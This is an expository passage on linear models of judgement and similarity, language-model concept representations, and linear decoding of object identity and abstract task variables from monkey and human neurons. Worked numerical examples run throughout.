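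The average values were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the judge, multiplying by Rₛ reduces this to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. A model can therefore be more accurate than a judge who has some valid nonlinear insight, as long as that insight adds less accuracy than the model's consistency does.

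Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reduces inconsistency without forcing the result to be linear. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a weighted sum fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. The title of Goldberg's 1968 article, *Simple models or simple processes?*, states the problem fairly. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) later found that models of the same data fit better when they included "scatter", the spread among the scores in a patient's profile. The psychologists' judgements were therefore close to linear, with systematic departures that a high correlation had made easy to overlook.

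The weights in such models are also less informative than they seem. Dawes and Corrigan chose weights at random, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against the outcome. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the average correlation with the psychiatric diagnoses was 0.30, almost the same as for the models of the psychologists. Random weights predicted the outcome better than the models of the judges in three of five data sets, and equal weights did so in all five.

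Large changes in the weights of a weighted sum often have little effect on the totals. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although the first gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse. If the cues themselves correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. A researcher who finds that a weighted sum fits an expert's judgements may therefore know whether each cue raises or lowers the judgement without knowing much about how important the cue is.

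The scale of the cues matters too. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. In the original analysis, 77% of the officers did better than their linear models. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models to the same predictions about the same firms, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

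Dawes thought that an expert's main contribution was knowing what to look for. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a weighted sum of the recorded features did. Recognising those features in a biopsy is a hard perceptual task, and the success of the weighted sum does not show whether the doctors recognised them by a linear process.

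### Similarity and distance

Researchers have no ready-made list of the cues people use to compare dogs, chairs or countries, so they often try to infer one from similarity judgements. In a geometric model, each object is a point in a space, and objects that seem less similar lie further apart. Multidimensional scaling finds positions that match people's ratings. For example, it can recover the colour wheel from similarity ratings of colours. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers can ask a language model for the same ratings. For musical pitch, a helix was the best fit to both people's ratings and a language model's.

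Tversky challenged geometric models of similarity in 1977. If dissimilarity is a distance, it must meet three conditions. No object can be closer to another object than to itself, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a (symmetry), and going from a to c by way of b can't be shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). Tversky's studies found that similarity judgements violate both symmetry and the triangle inequality, and that people rate the same pair differently in different contexts. He also doubted that a few quantitative dimensions are a good way to represent faces, countries or personalities.

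In Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, each object has a set of features, and the similarity of a to b is

θ·(features they share) − α·(features only a has) − β·(features only b has).

People pay more attention to the object they are asked about, so α can be larger than β. Suppose an obscure country and a famous one share two known features. The obscure country has one other known feature, and the famous one has six others. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the obscure country's similarity to the famous one is 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The famous country's similarity to the obscure one is 2 − 3 − 0.1 = −1.1.

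This formula can be computed from vectors. If each object is a list of ones and zeros, the number of shared features is the dot product a·b, and the number that only a has is a·a − a·b. Tversky's evidence is a problem for comparing objects by distance or by cosine similarity, which is also the same in both directions, but the objects could still be represented as vectors.

The evidence also has weak points. Psychologists who later tried to extend Tversky's work on asymmetry found asymmetries in ratings much less robust than they had expected. Violations of the triangle inequality are hard to establish from ratings alone, because a rating scale has no natural zero. If people rate three dissimilarities as 1, 1 and 5, the inequality fails, since 1 + 1 is less than 5. Adding 3 to every rating gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. Some constant will always remove the violations, though it may have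 to be implausibly large.

Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, combined the triangle inequality with the assumption that distances along a straight line add up. This second assumption prevents a researcher from freely adding a constant to every distance to satisfy the inequality. For example, if three objects on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2, adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 5, which no longer add up. Tversky and Gati hypothesized that objects differing in two separable ways would seem more different than the two assumptions together allow, and studied this with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms.

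Another reply to Tversky keeps the points fixed and lets attention vary. Suppose each object has one coordinate for how brightly it glows and another for how round it is. A lamp is at (1, 0), the moon at (1, 1) and a ball at (0, 1). Someone comparing the lamp with the moon may attend only to glow, which makes their distance 0. Comparing the moon with the ball may draw attention only to roundness, and the distance is again 0. The lamp and the ball differ in both respects, so their distance is 1 whichever one the person attends to. This is more than the sum of the other two distances, so the judgements violate the triangle inequality even though the points stay fixed. Attention weights like those in exemplar models of categories can therefore explain such violations, but a model with new weights for every pair could fit almost any pattern of judgements. *A quantum geometric model of similarity*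 accepts Tversky's demonstrations as compelling and still proposes a geometric account.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

People can also judge similarity without a rating scale. In an odd-one-out task, which Hebart and colleagues used in 2020, a person sees three objects and picks the one that least resembles the others. The choice also identifies the pair that seems most alike.

Du and colleagues applied the method to people and AI models in 2025. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they analysed 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, made by people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. They fitted a separate set of 66 dimensions to the choices of each. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret. They aligned strongly with the human dimensions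 and with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces and places.

The fitting method, called sparse positive similarity embedding, gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them near zero. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. For a dog, a cat and a hammer, the predicted probability that someone pairs the dog with the cat is

exp(dog·cat) / [exp(dog·cat) + exp(dog·hammer) + exp(cat·hammer)].

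Suppose the dog and the cat each score 2 on "animal" and 0 on "tool", and the hammer scores 0 and 2. The dot product is 4 for the dog and cat, and 0 for each pair that includes the hammer. The probability of choosing the dog and cat as the most similar pair is then about 96%. Replacing the hammer with a wolf would lower that probability, because the wolf resembles both. Fixed vectors can therefore produce one kind of context effect, in which the third item changes how likely the other two are to be paired.

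The method assumes that similarity is a sum of contributions from separate dimensions, so finding 66 dimensions does not test that assumption. How well the dimensions predict new choices is a better test, although other models might predict those choices equally well. The dimensions also come from the choices ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini made, not from their activation vectors. Two systems can make the same choices for different reasons, as Hoffman warned about human judges.

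Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, searched language models for each concept's "expert" neurons, whose individual activity helps to distinguish sentences about that concept from other sentences. They compared the overlap between two concepts' sets of experts with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.79 in three models of different sizes, not far below the 0.84 agreement between people. Cosine similarity between the models' vectors for single words never correlated with the ratings above 0.25.

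Counting shared neurons resembles Tversky's comparison of feature sets, but the researchers found very similar correlations when they listed every neuron's score for a concept and took the cosine between two such lists, so the result doesn't favour sets over vectors. The comparison with word vectors was also uneven. The researchers used 400 sentences about each concept to find the expert neurons but derived each word vector from the word alone, so context may explain much of the gap.

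### Analogies as parallelograms

The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", which suggests a way to solve analogies. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", a program computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If the result exactly equals that word's vector, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

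Accuracy depends heavily on the test. The GloVe word vectors mentioned earlier did much worse on BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Results also depend on the relation. Lee and colleagues cite work that found linear representations in two language models for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for less frequent pairings such as company and chief executive.

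Some relations can't form exact parallelograms whatever the training data. Suppose one vector v leads from each animal to its category. Then dog + v = animal and cat + v = animal, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same vector. With opposites, if v leads from "hot" to "cold" and also from "cold" to "hot", then v = −v, so v is zero and the two words have the same vector. People understand both relations easily. A program might still get such analogies right, because the vector it computes only has to be nearer to the right word's vector than to any other word's.

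That tolerance also makes a high score less informative. When b − a is short compared with the usual spacing between words, the nearest word to b − a + c may be c itself. If the test excludes c as an answer, the program returns another nearby word, which may be correct only because related words sit close together. Analogy scores are therefore better evidence of a consistent direction if researchers also check how often the program succeeds without adding the offset.

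The parallelogram model can also be tested against people's judgements of similarity. If people judge how similar two relations are by the distance between their offsets, their judgements must meet the same three conditions that Tversky tested for objects. For example, people would have to judge that "king is to queen" resembles "man is to woman" exactly as much as the second relation resembles the first. A program that solves analogies accurately would not show that people's judgements meet these conditions, because its score depends only on whether it finds the expected word.

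### Reading ratings from word vectors

A related technique, semantic projection, ranks words along a scale, which a single similarity score between two words cannot do. To rank animals by size, a researcher subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and takes the dot product of each animal's vector with the result. Suppose size and danger are the two axes of a plane, with a wolf at (2, 4) and a horse at (4, 2). Projecting onto the size axis ranks the horse above the wolf, and projecting onto the danger axis ranks the wolf above the horse.

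Semantic projection is a linear readout without a threshold, but the researcher builds its direction from a few chosen words instead of fitting it to people's ratings. It is therefore much less likely to match those ratings by accident than a regression with hundreds of adjustable weights. A match would mean that the word vectors contain the information needed to predict the ratings in an accessible form. People might still judge size in a different way, for example by picturing a horse next to a wolf.

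Vectors learned from text may also miss some of what people know from seeing things. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concept representations from the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict people's similarity ratings, odd-one-out choices and ratings on particular features. The study reported that the representations had human-like structure overall but diverged from human judgements on visually grounded dimensions.

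## Reading object identity from visual cortex with a weighted sum

Recordings from an animal's neurons can reveal some of the features it has built internally, which behavioural experiments can't show directly. Neuroscientists have found that when a monkey looks at a picture, a weighted sum of firing rates in its visual cortex is often enough to tell which object it saw. In one large study, the weighted sums also did best and worst on the same tasks as people.

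Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. Signals from the eye reach it through a series of earlier areas, including V1, V2 and V4.

### Decoding a population of neurons

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activity in IT distinguishes cars from other objects. They show a monkey several hundred pictures and count how often each recorded neuron fires in a short window after each picture appears. The firing rates for one picture form its activation vector. The researcher labels some of the pictures "car" or "not car", fits the weights of a linear readout to their activation vectors and labels, and tests the readout on the remaining pictures.

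Neuroscientists usually call such a readout a decoder. To choose among eight categories, the researcher fits eight decoders, each separating one category from the other seven, and picks the category whose decoder gives the highest weighted sum.

A readout must be tested on new data, because with enough neurons and few enough pictures it can separate almost any grouping of those pictures. Showing an old picture again tests only whether the neurons respond consistently. Researchers can test whether the readout has learned something about a car, for example, by showing the same car at a different size and angle.

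A high score shows that a weighted sum of neural activity can recover object identity. A single neuron could plausibly compute such a sum, with its synapses as the weights and its firing threshold as the cut-off. But the computer found the weights using the correct answers, and the monkey's brain may contain no neuron that applies them.

### Untangling objects

The retina's activity must already contain the information needed to recognise an object, since the rest of the brain has no other source for it. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue that recognition is hard because of the format of this information. About a million cells carry signals out of each eye, so the retina's response to one glimpse of a face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns sideways, the point moves along a curve. If the face can also tilt up and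 down, its possible points form a curved surface, which they call an object manifold. The manifolds of two faces don't cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat boundary can separate them.

In this account, each stage from V1 to IT takes about 20 milliseconds and flattens the manifolds a little, until a flat boundary can separate one object from the rest. Linear stages could not do this, because any number of them in sequence is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

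An eye with only two receptors shows how a nonlinear stage can make a linear readout possible. Suppose the receptors' activities, p and q, are +1 in light and −1 in darkness. An edge falls between the receptors when only one is lit. Detecting an edge is the XOR problem again, so no weighted sum of p and q can do it. But suppose two more units compute p − q and q − p and replace negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for an edge in either direction and to 0 when both receptors are lit or both are dark, so a linear readout of these units can detect the edge. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that some cells in V1 could pool the outputs of simpler cells in a similar way, which would make them more tolerant of changes, especially in an object's position.

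DiCarlo and Cox did not know how the later stages untangle objects, but suggested some possibilities. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which spreads the data over a much larger space. Each stage could also devote more neurons to features that are common in the real world. And because successive glimpses usually show the same object, the brain could use their timing to learn which changes in the image don't change the object's identity.

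They also acknowledged that "untangling followed by a linear readout" and "one complicated nonlinear decision about the retinal image" are largely two names for the same computation, since any linear readout of IT is a highly nonlinear function of the image. They preferred to split the process in two because this fits the structure of the visual pathway and leaves a last step simple enough for one neuron.

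### Early evidence from IT

DiCarlo and Cox illustrated untangled faces with 500 simulated IT neurons whose tuning they had chosen themselves, but the real evidence came from recordings. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) recorded from more than 300 sites in two monkeys as they passively viewed 77 grey-scale pictures from eight groups, such as foods, vehicles and human faces. With 256 sites, a linear readout identified the group 94% of the time and the individual picture 72% of the time, while guessing would give 12.5% and 1.3%. The readout needed very few spikes, and it still got the group right 70% of the time from a single 12.5-millisecond window with an average of only 0.18 spikes per site.

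Those tests used new presentations of the same pictures. When the researchers fitted the readout to 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, it identified the groups almost as accurately. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced the eight groups with random sets of objects, so the readout's accuracy was not due only to an ability to separate arbitrary groups.

A readout fitted to objects at one position and size also worked at others, with performance falling by less than 10%. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same kind of readout failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. Yet Hung and colleagues also read an object's rough position and size from the same IT sites. This fits DiCarlo and Cox's view that individual IT neurons need not respond identically wherever an object appears. If moving an object shifts the population's activity along a flat surface, one weighted sum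 can recover the object's identity and another its position.

Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones with more than 64 sites. This suggests that a linear readout missed little of the information, although a flexible classifier might need more than 77 pictures to find the rest. Hung and colleagues cautioned that the brain may not use the same coding scheme as their readout.

### Comparing readouts with people

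Accuracy is weak evidence of which brain area supports recognition, because a readout usually becomes more accurate as researchers add neurons. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, therefore asked whether a readout's accuracy varies across tasks in the same way as people's.

The researchers made 5,760 grey-scale images by placing 3D models of 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories, on unrelated natural backgrounds. Each object's size, position and angle were fixed at the lowest of three levels of difficulty and varied at the higher two. The 104 human participants saw each image for a tenth of a second and then chose among eight categories, eight cars or eight faces. Testing each of these 24 targets at all three levels gave 72 tests. The researchers dropped the eight hardest face tests, on which people did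 no better than chance, leaving 64.

The score on each test was d′, which compares how often people report an object when it is present with how often they report it when it is absent. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct when guessing would give 50%. People averaged 3.46 on categories, 1.49 on individual cars and 0.50 on individual faces.

The neural data came from two macaque monkeys that only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Electrodes recorded from 128 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and most sites picked up several neurons at once. The monkeys saw each image at least 28 times, and usually about 50. The researchers averaged the firing rates from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. They fitted linear readouts to some of the images and used the remaining images to compute a d′ for each of the 64 tests.

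The study compared each readout with people on two measures. "Consistency" is the rank correlation between the readout's 64 scores and the human scores, and "performance" is the median ratio of the readout's score to the human score. Suppose people score 4, 2 and 1 on three tests. A readout that scores 2, 1 and 0.5 has a consistency of 1 but a performance of 0.5. One that scores 1, 2 and 4 has a performance of 1 but a consistency of −1, because it does best where people do worst. Individual people had a median consistency of 0.929 with the pooled human scores, so a readout had to come close to that to pass.

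Majaj and colleagues tested 944 types of readout, which they call "linking hypotheses". The table gives the main comparisons.

| Activity used by the readout | Match to the human pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels, a simulated V1, or features from older computer vision programs | Poor |
| Average firing rates in V4 | Poor, even with more sites or another type of linear readout |
| Average firing rates at about 100 or more IT sites | As good as an individual person's |
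| IT rates in time bins as short as 10 milliseconds | No better than average IT rates |
| IT rates with the sites' shared trial-to-trial variation kept intact | No better than average IT rates |
| Face-selective IT sites for face tests and other IT sites for the rest | No better than average IT rates |

V4 carried enough information for its readouts to beat people on some tests in which the objects' size, position and angle stayed fixed, but they did worse than people when these varied. Adding neurons could not correct both differences from human performance. The researchers estimated that about 22,000 V4 sites would match the typical human accuracy, so V4 might have looked sufficient if only accuracy had been compared. In another comparison, using 32 tests in which every object appeared at the centre, consistency was 0.868 for IT and −0.196 for V4, with 58 sites in each, and 0.887 for individual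 people.

Weighted sums of IT responses matched the human pattern whether the researchers fitted the weights to 80% of the images, to 20%, or to all but two images per class. Matching human accuracy would take many more neurons than they recorded. They estimated that 529 sites would be enough if responses were averaged over many presentations. But a single neuron carries less information than a site that picks up several, which doubles the number, and people see each image only once, which multiplies it by about 60. That gives roughly 60,000 neurons, with about 40 training images per object. This is a long extrapolation from 168 sites, and shared noise between neurons could change it, but the estimate is far below the roughly 10 million neurons that send signals out of IT.

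### What the match with people shows

The study compares monkeys' neurons with people's choices, so it assumes that both species find the same tasks easy and hard. The close match between the readout of monkey IT and people's performance gives this assumption some support, because it would be unlikely otherwise. The readout matched even though the monkeys had little experience of planes, boats or cars. Majaj and colleagues conclude that primates share a general representation of shape, from which an individual can learn to name particular objects. But their data can't show whether a monkey makes a mistake when the readout of its own IT activity gives the wrong object. They also averaged the scores over many images, so a readout could match the human pattern while getting different images wrong than people do.

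Majaj and colleagues compared different kinds of neural activity using only linear readouts. Their result for V4 rules out a weighted sum of V4 rates as the basis of recognition, but a nonlinear readout of V4 might do much better. IT receives much of its input from V4 and may be computing such a readout. Majaj and colleagues deliberately left aside how IT responses arise. Network models address that question, such as the one Yamins, Hong and colleagues describe in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*.

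Still, the match with people is stronger evidence than accurate decoding alone, because many readouts that could identify objects failed to reproduce the human pattern. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) combined the readout with a model of how single IT neurons change with visual experience, and predicted how people's recognition changes without feedback. Showing that the brain uses these signals requires changing them, for example by stimulating IT. Researchers have reanalysed the Majaj recordings to study a separate question, whether a category keeps the same direction when an object moves or turns.

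### Axes in a space of faces

A linear readout estimates a concept from the firing of neurons. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, studied the reverse direction, how the firing of single neurons depends on the features of a face. They described each face with 50 numbers, half for its shape and half for other aspects of its appearance, so each face was a point in a "face space". According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, the researchers showed 2,000 faces to two macaques and recorded 205 neurons in face-selective parts of the temporal lobe.

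Chang and Tsao found that each of these cells fired at a rate proportional to a face's position along a single axis. Changes at right angles to that axis made little difference. In an exemplar model, each cell would instead fire most for one particular face and less for faces further from it.

Suppose a cell fires at a rate of 10 + 2x + y, where x and y are a face's positions on two of the dimensions. Faces at (1, 0) and (0, 2) both produce a rate of 12, although they look different. A second cell with a rate of 10 + x − y fires at 11 for the first face and 8 for the second. Together, the two rates determine x and y. Chang and Tsao confirmed that single cells are ambiguous by constructing very different faces that produced identical responses in a cell. They also reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells.

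If every cell's rate is a weighted sum of the features, and the cells have enough different axes, a linear readout can recover all the features. But a linear readout can also work when the rates are not weighted sums. DiCarlo and Cox's simulated neurons had bell-shaped tuning, with each neuron firing most for a particular view, and a flat boundary could still separate the two faces. Successful decoding of a population is therefore weak evidence of how each neuron responds.

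A strict axis code can make some identities impossible to read linearly. If one face lies halfway between two others, each cell's firing rate for it is halfway between the cell's rates for the other two. Any weighted sum of the rates also falls halfway, so no threshold can separate the middle face from both of the others. Such cases are much rarer in 50 dimensions than in two, but they show that a code can have directions for facial features without having one for each person.

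The axes also depend on how researchers construct the face space. If a cell's firing rate is proportional to the area of the eyes, plotting it against eye width gives a curve rather than a straight line. Tsao's laboratory later made further recordings because it was still unclear whether the original 50-dimensional model explained face cells best. Tsao said in a press release (Medical Xpress, 2017) that many steps of computation lie between the image and face cells, and that the code was simple "once we found the proper axes".

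### Reading memory from the same area

IT activity also depends on whether the monkey has seen a picture before. Meyer and Rust (2018), in *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, trained two monkeys to report whether a picture was new or had appeared once earlier in the session. The two appearances were 1 to 64 trials apart (about 4.5 seconds to 4.8 minutes). When a picture reappeared immediately, the monkeys called it familiar 98% and 94% of the time. After 64 trials, these rates fell to 27% and 54%.

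Neurons in IT tend to fire less when a picture reappears. The drop averaged about 11% for an immediate repeat and shrank as the gap between viewings grew. The simplest readout of familiarity would therefore count all the spikes and classify a picture as familiar if the total is low. Meyer and Rust compared this rule with a readout that weighted each neuron, positively or negatively, by how well it distinguished new pictures from familiar ones. The weighted readout better predicted how quickly the monkeys forgot and how their reaction times varied.

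Both rules are linear, since a total spike count is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. The experiment therefore supports using unequal weights, but it doesn't show that linear readouts are better than nonlinear ones. Unequal weights help because many neurons carry little information about familiarity. If only ten neurons in a hundred change their firing, and all have equal and independent noise, including the other ninety cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third. Equal weights did much better in the studies of expert judgement that Dawes described, but in those studies researchers had already chosen cues that were likely to matter.

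Meyer and Rust measured neurons and behaviour in the same animals, unlike the Majaj study. But no single session yielded enough neurons, so they combined 799 units from 27 sessions as though they had recorded them all at once. This assumes that units from different sessions vary independently. The results also show that IT does more than identify objects. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) note in their editorial, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, that IT is critical for several forms of visual memory and that its neurons can change their activity during learning.

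### Attention and timing

Most of these experiments showed one object at a time. *Object decoding with attention in inferior temporal cortex* reports decoding from the activity of about 200 IT neurons while monkeys viewed three objects at once. Until a monkey attended to one of the objects, the neurons carried much less information about each object's identity and position than when that object appeared alone. High accuracy with isolated objects therefore doesn't mean a readout can recover everything in a crowded scene.

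The responses of IT neurons also change within a fraction of a second. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex*, filtered images into five bands, from coarse outlines to fine detail, and recorded 266 IT neurons in two monkeys. Among neurons that responded significantly more to one band than to the others, 40% responded most to the coarsest band and 16% to the finest between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. In the next 100 milliseconds, the figures were 38% and 47%.

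A change like this can alter a concept's direction and still leave a fixed readout possible. Suppose a concept first raises one neuron's activity and later raises another's instead. The two directions are at right angles, but a readout that adds the two neurons' activity works at both times. If the concept instead raises one neuron's activity at first and lowers it later, and affects no other neurons, no fixed set of weights will work at both times.

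Majaj and colleagues found that average IT firing rates matched the human pattern over a range of time windows, but they fitted new weights for each window, so the result doesn't show that the same weights would work throughout. Toosi and colleagues measured responses to coarse and fine detail and found that a neuron's contribution to reading coarse and fine detail was unrelated to its contribution to reading object category. Their results are good evidence that IT activity changes over time, but they don't show whether the direction for a category such as "face" also changes.

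## Recordings that test whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts

A readout trained on examples from every context can decode a concept even if the concept has a different direction in each one, so researchers have to compare contexts to find out whether the direction stays the same. Neuroscientists who have done this have found some concepts that keep roughly the same direction, others that are easy to decode but don't keep it, and a few whose direction seems to reverse.

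### Why decoding is a weak test

Many neurons respond to several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the four-object example, where s stands for shape and c for colour, a neuron might fire at a rate of 10 + 2s + c. This is linear mixed selectivity, because the rate is a weighted sum of the two variables. If a population contains only neurons of this kind, the four objects lie on a plane in activation space however many neurons it has, and no linear readout can solve XOR. A neuron that fires at a rate of 10 + 2s + c + s·c has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Adding it to the population means the four objects no longer lie on one plane, so a linear readout can solve XOR.

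*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 paper by Rigotti and colleagues for the point that nonlinear mixing adds dimensions to a population's activity. With more dimensions, a linear readout can separate more groupings. For example, there are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Suppose three two-valued variables define the conditions and each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of them. The conditions then sit at the corners of a box, and a flat boundary can make only seven of the 35 splits, the Type I and Type IV problems of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. If each condition instead produces a random pattern of firing across seven or more neurons, a flat boundary can almost always make all 35, but the random patterns carry no information about what any of the conditions have in common.

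### Measuring a change of direction

The abstraction score and cross-condition generalization are stricter tests. To see how they relate to ordinary decoding, let the third unit in the four-object example carry k·s·c, so that k sets the strength of the nonlinear mixing. Turning a circle into a square now changes the activity by (2, 0, 2k) if the object is red and by (2, 0, −2k) if it is blue. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity of these two vectors:

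(4 − 4k²) / (4 + 4k²) = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

The table shows how accurate different linear readouts would be if each unit also had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| k | Abstraction score | Shape, trained on all four objects | Shape, trained on red and tested on blue | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 84% | 75% | 69% |
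| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 84% | 9% | 98% |

In every row, ordinary decoding of shape is 84% accurate and would be perfect without noise. This accuracy does not show that, when k is 2, a readout trained on red objects would usually misclassify the shape of blue ones.

The figures for blue objects follow from a formula in Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?* If a readout follows the concept's direction in one context, its accuracy in another is approximately

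Φ(α·d / 2σ),

where α is the abstraction score, d is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, σ is the noise along the readout's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Consistent directions therefore help less when the classes are close together or the neurons are noisy.

The formula also assumes that the threshold sits midway between the two classes in the new context. Otherwise a readout can fail even though the abstraction score is 1. Suppose a single unit has activity s + 3c, which is 4 for a red square and 2 for a red circle. A readout trained on red objects puts its threshold at 3. Blue squares and circles produce −2 and −4, so the readout classifies both as circles. Shape has the same direction for both colours, but changing the colour from red to blue moves both values below the threshold.

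### Monkeys that switch between two rules

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to recordings from two monkeys performing a task with two hidden contexts. The monkey held down a button and saw one of four abstract images. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses led to a reward for only two of the four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to all four images reversed without warning.

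The monkeys did worse than chance on the first image after a reversal, as expected if they were still following the old rule. They then did better than chance on the remaining images the first time each appeared under the new rule. They had inferred from one or more images that the rule had changed for the others too.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they also count as prefrontal. They pooled neurons from different sessions into one population for analysis. The task's eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the correct action, and the "value", meaning whether a correct response earned a reward.

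Just before the neurons could respond to a new image, a linear readout could decode most of the 35 splits in all three areas, but very few generalized to conditions it had not trained on. Context and the value of the previous trial generalized in all three areas. The previous action generalized in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a readout could decode it there.

After the image appeared, a readout of context trained on every condition was still about 90% accurate in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but cross-condition generalization fell to chance. Before the image appeared, the same kind of readout had also been about 90% accurate in the anterior cingulate cortex, with cross-condition generalization of about 80%. The same decoding accuracy can therefore occur with quite different geometries in a real brain.

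The direction might change because each image requires opposite actions in the two contexts, so the monkey has to combine image and context nonlinearly, as in XOR, to choose the right one. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that this mixing explains the loss of generalization, but the decision happened too quickly for them to analyse the geometry during it.

They also found that cross-condition generalization for context was lower on error trials than on correct trials, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each prefrontal area. All three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, but these drops were not significant, and the estimates were about three times as uncertain. The monkeys' performance may have depended on the format of the information about context, but the data don't rule out that some of the information was missing on error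 trials.

Artificial networks can develop a similar geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the second hidden layer, linear readouts averaged about 96% accuracy across all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report showed significant cross-condition generalization.

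### Learning the hidden rule in a few minutes

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, studied people who were still learning a task similar to the one the monkeys had mastered before their recordings began. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025), a dissertation covering the same experiment, describes 17 epilepsy patients who learned whether to press left or right for each of four images. A correct response earned 25 or 5 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct responses reversed without warning.

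A patient who understood this could change their response to the other three images after one error. Patients did so in some sessions and relearned each image separately in others. The analysis excluded sessions in which patients never learned the responses. The remaining 36 sessions provided recordings from 2,694 neurons in six brain areas, including 494 in the hippocampus.

Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a format that generalized across conditions, and only in sessions where patients made the inference. The average accuracy of ordinary decoding across all 35 splits also rose, from 57% in sessions without inference to 62% with it. Decoding of context was not significantly better than chance in sessions without inference. When patients made the inference, their hippocampal activity therefore contained more information about context, in a more consistent format.

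The sessions with and without inference involved partly different patients, who could have differed in other ways. But five patients failed to make the inference in their first session and succeeded in their second, after the researchers explained the hidden rule during a break of typically about four minutes. These patients still had to learn the responses to a new set of images. Courellis reports a similar hippocampal geometry whether patients discovered the rule themselves or heard it from the researchers. A fixed difference between patients is therefore a less likely explanation, although the groups were small.

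### From V4 to IT

In both of those experiments, the animals' success depended on the variable the researchers were trying to decode. Yang and colleagues instead tested two concepts that nobody had taught the animals, by reanalysing the Majaj recordings from V4 and IT for four of the eight object categories.

| | Without limbs | With limbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | Boats | Tables |
| Natural | Fruits | Animals |

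The researchers measured the direction for "natural" from boats to fruits and again from tables to animals. For "limbed", they compared the direction from boats to tables with the direction from fruits to animals. They had recordings from only 88 sites in V4, so they repeatedly drew random samples of 88 from the 168 IT sites to compare equal numbers.

The abstraction score was about 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both concepts, on a scale from −1 to 1. In IT, a readout trained in one context and tested in the other was 60% accurate for "limbed" and 66% for "natural", compared with 37% and 39% in V4 and 50% for guessing.

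Accuracy below 50% suggests that the directions in V4 were partly opposed, as in the last row of the table for the four objects. This would happen if the product of the two concepts had a larger effect on V4 than either concept alone. The biggest difference in V4 activity would then separate animals and boats from tables and fruits, perhaps because of visual features that these particular objects happen to share.

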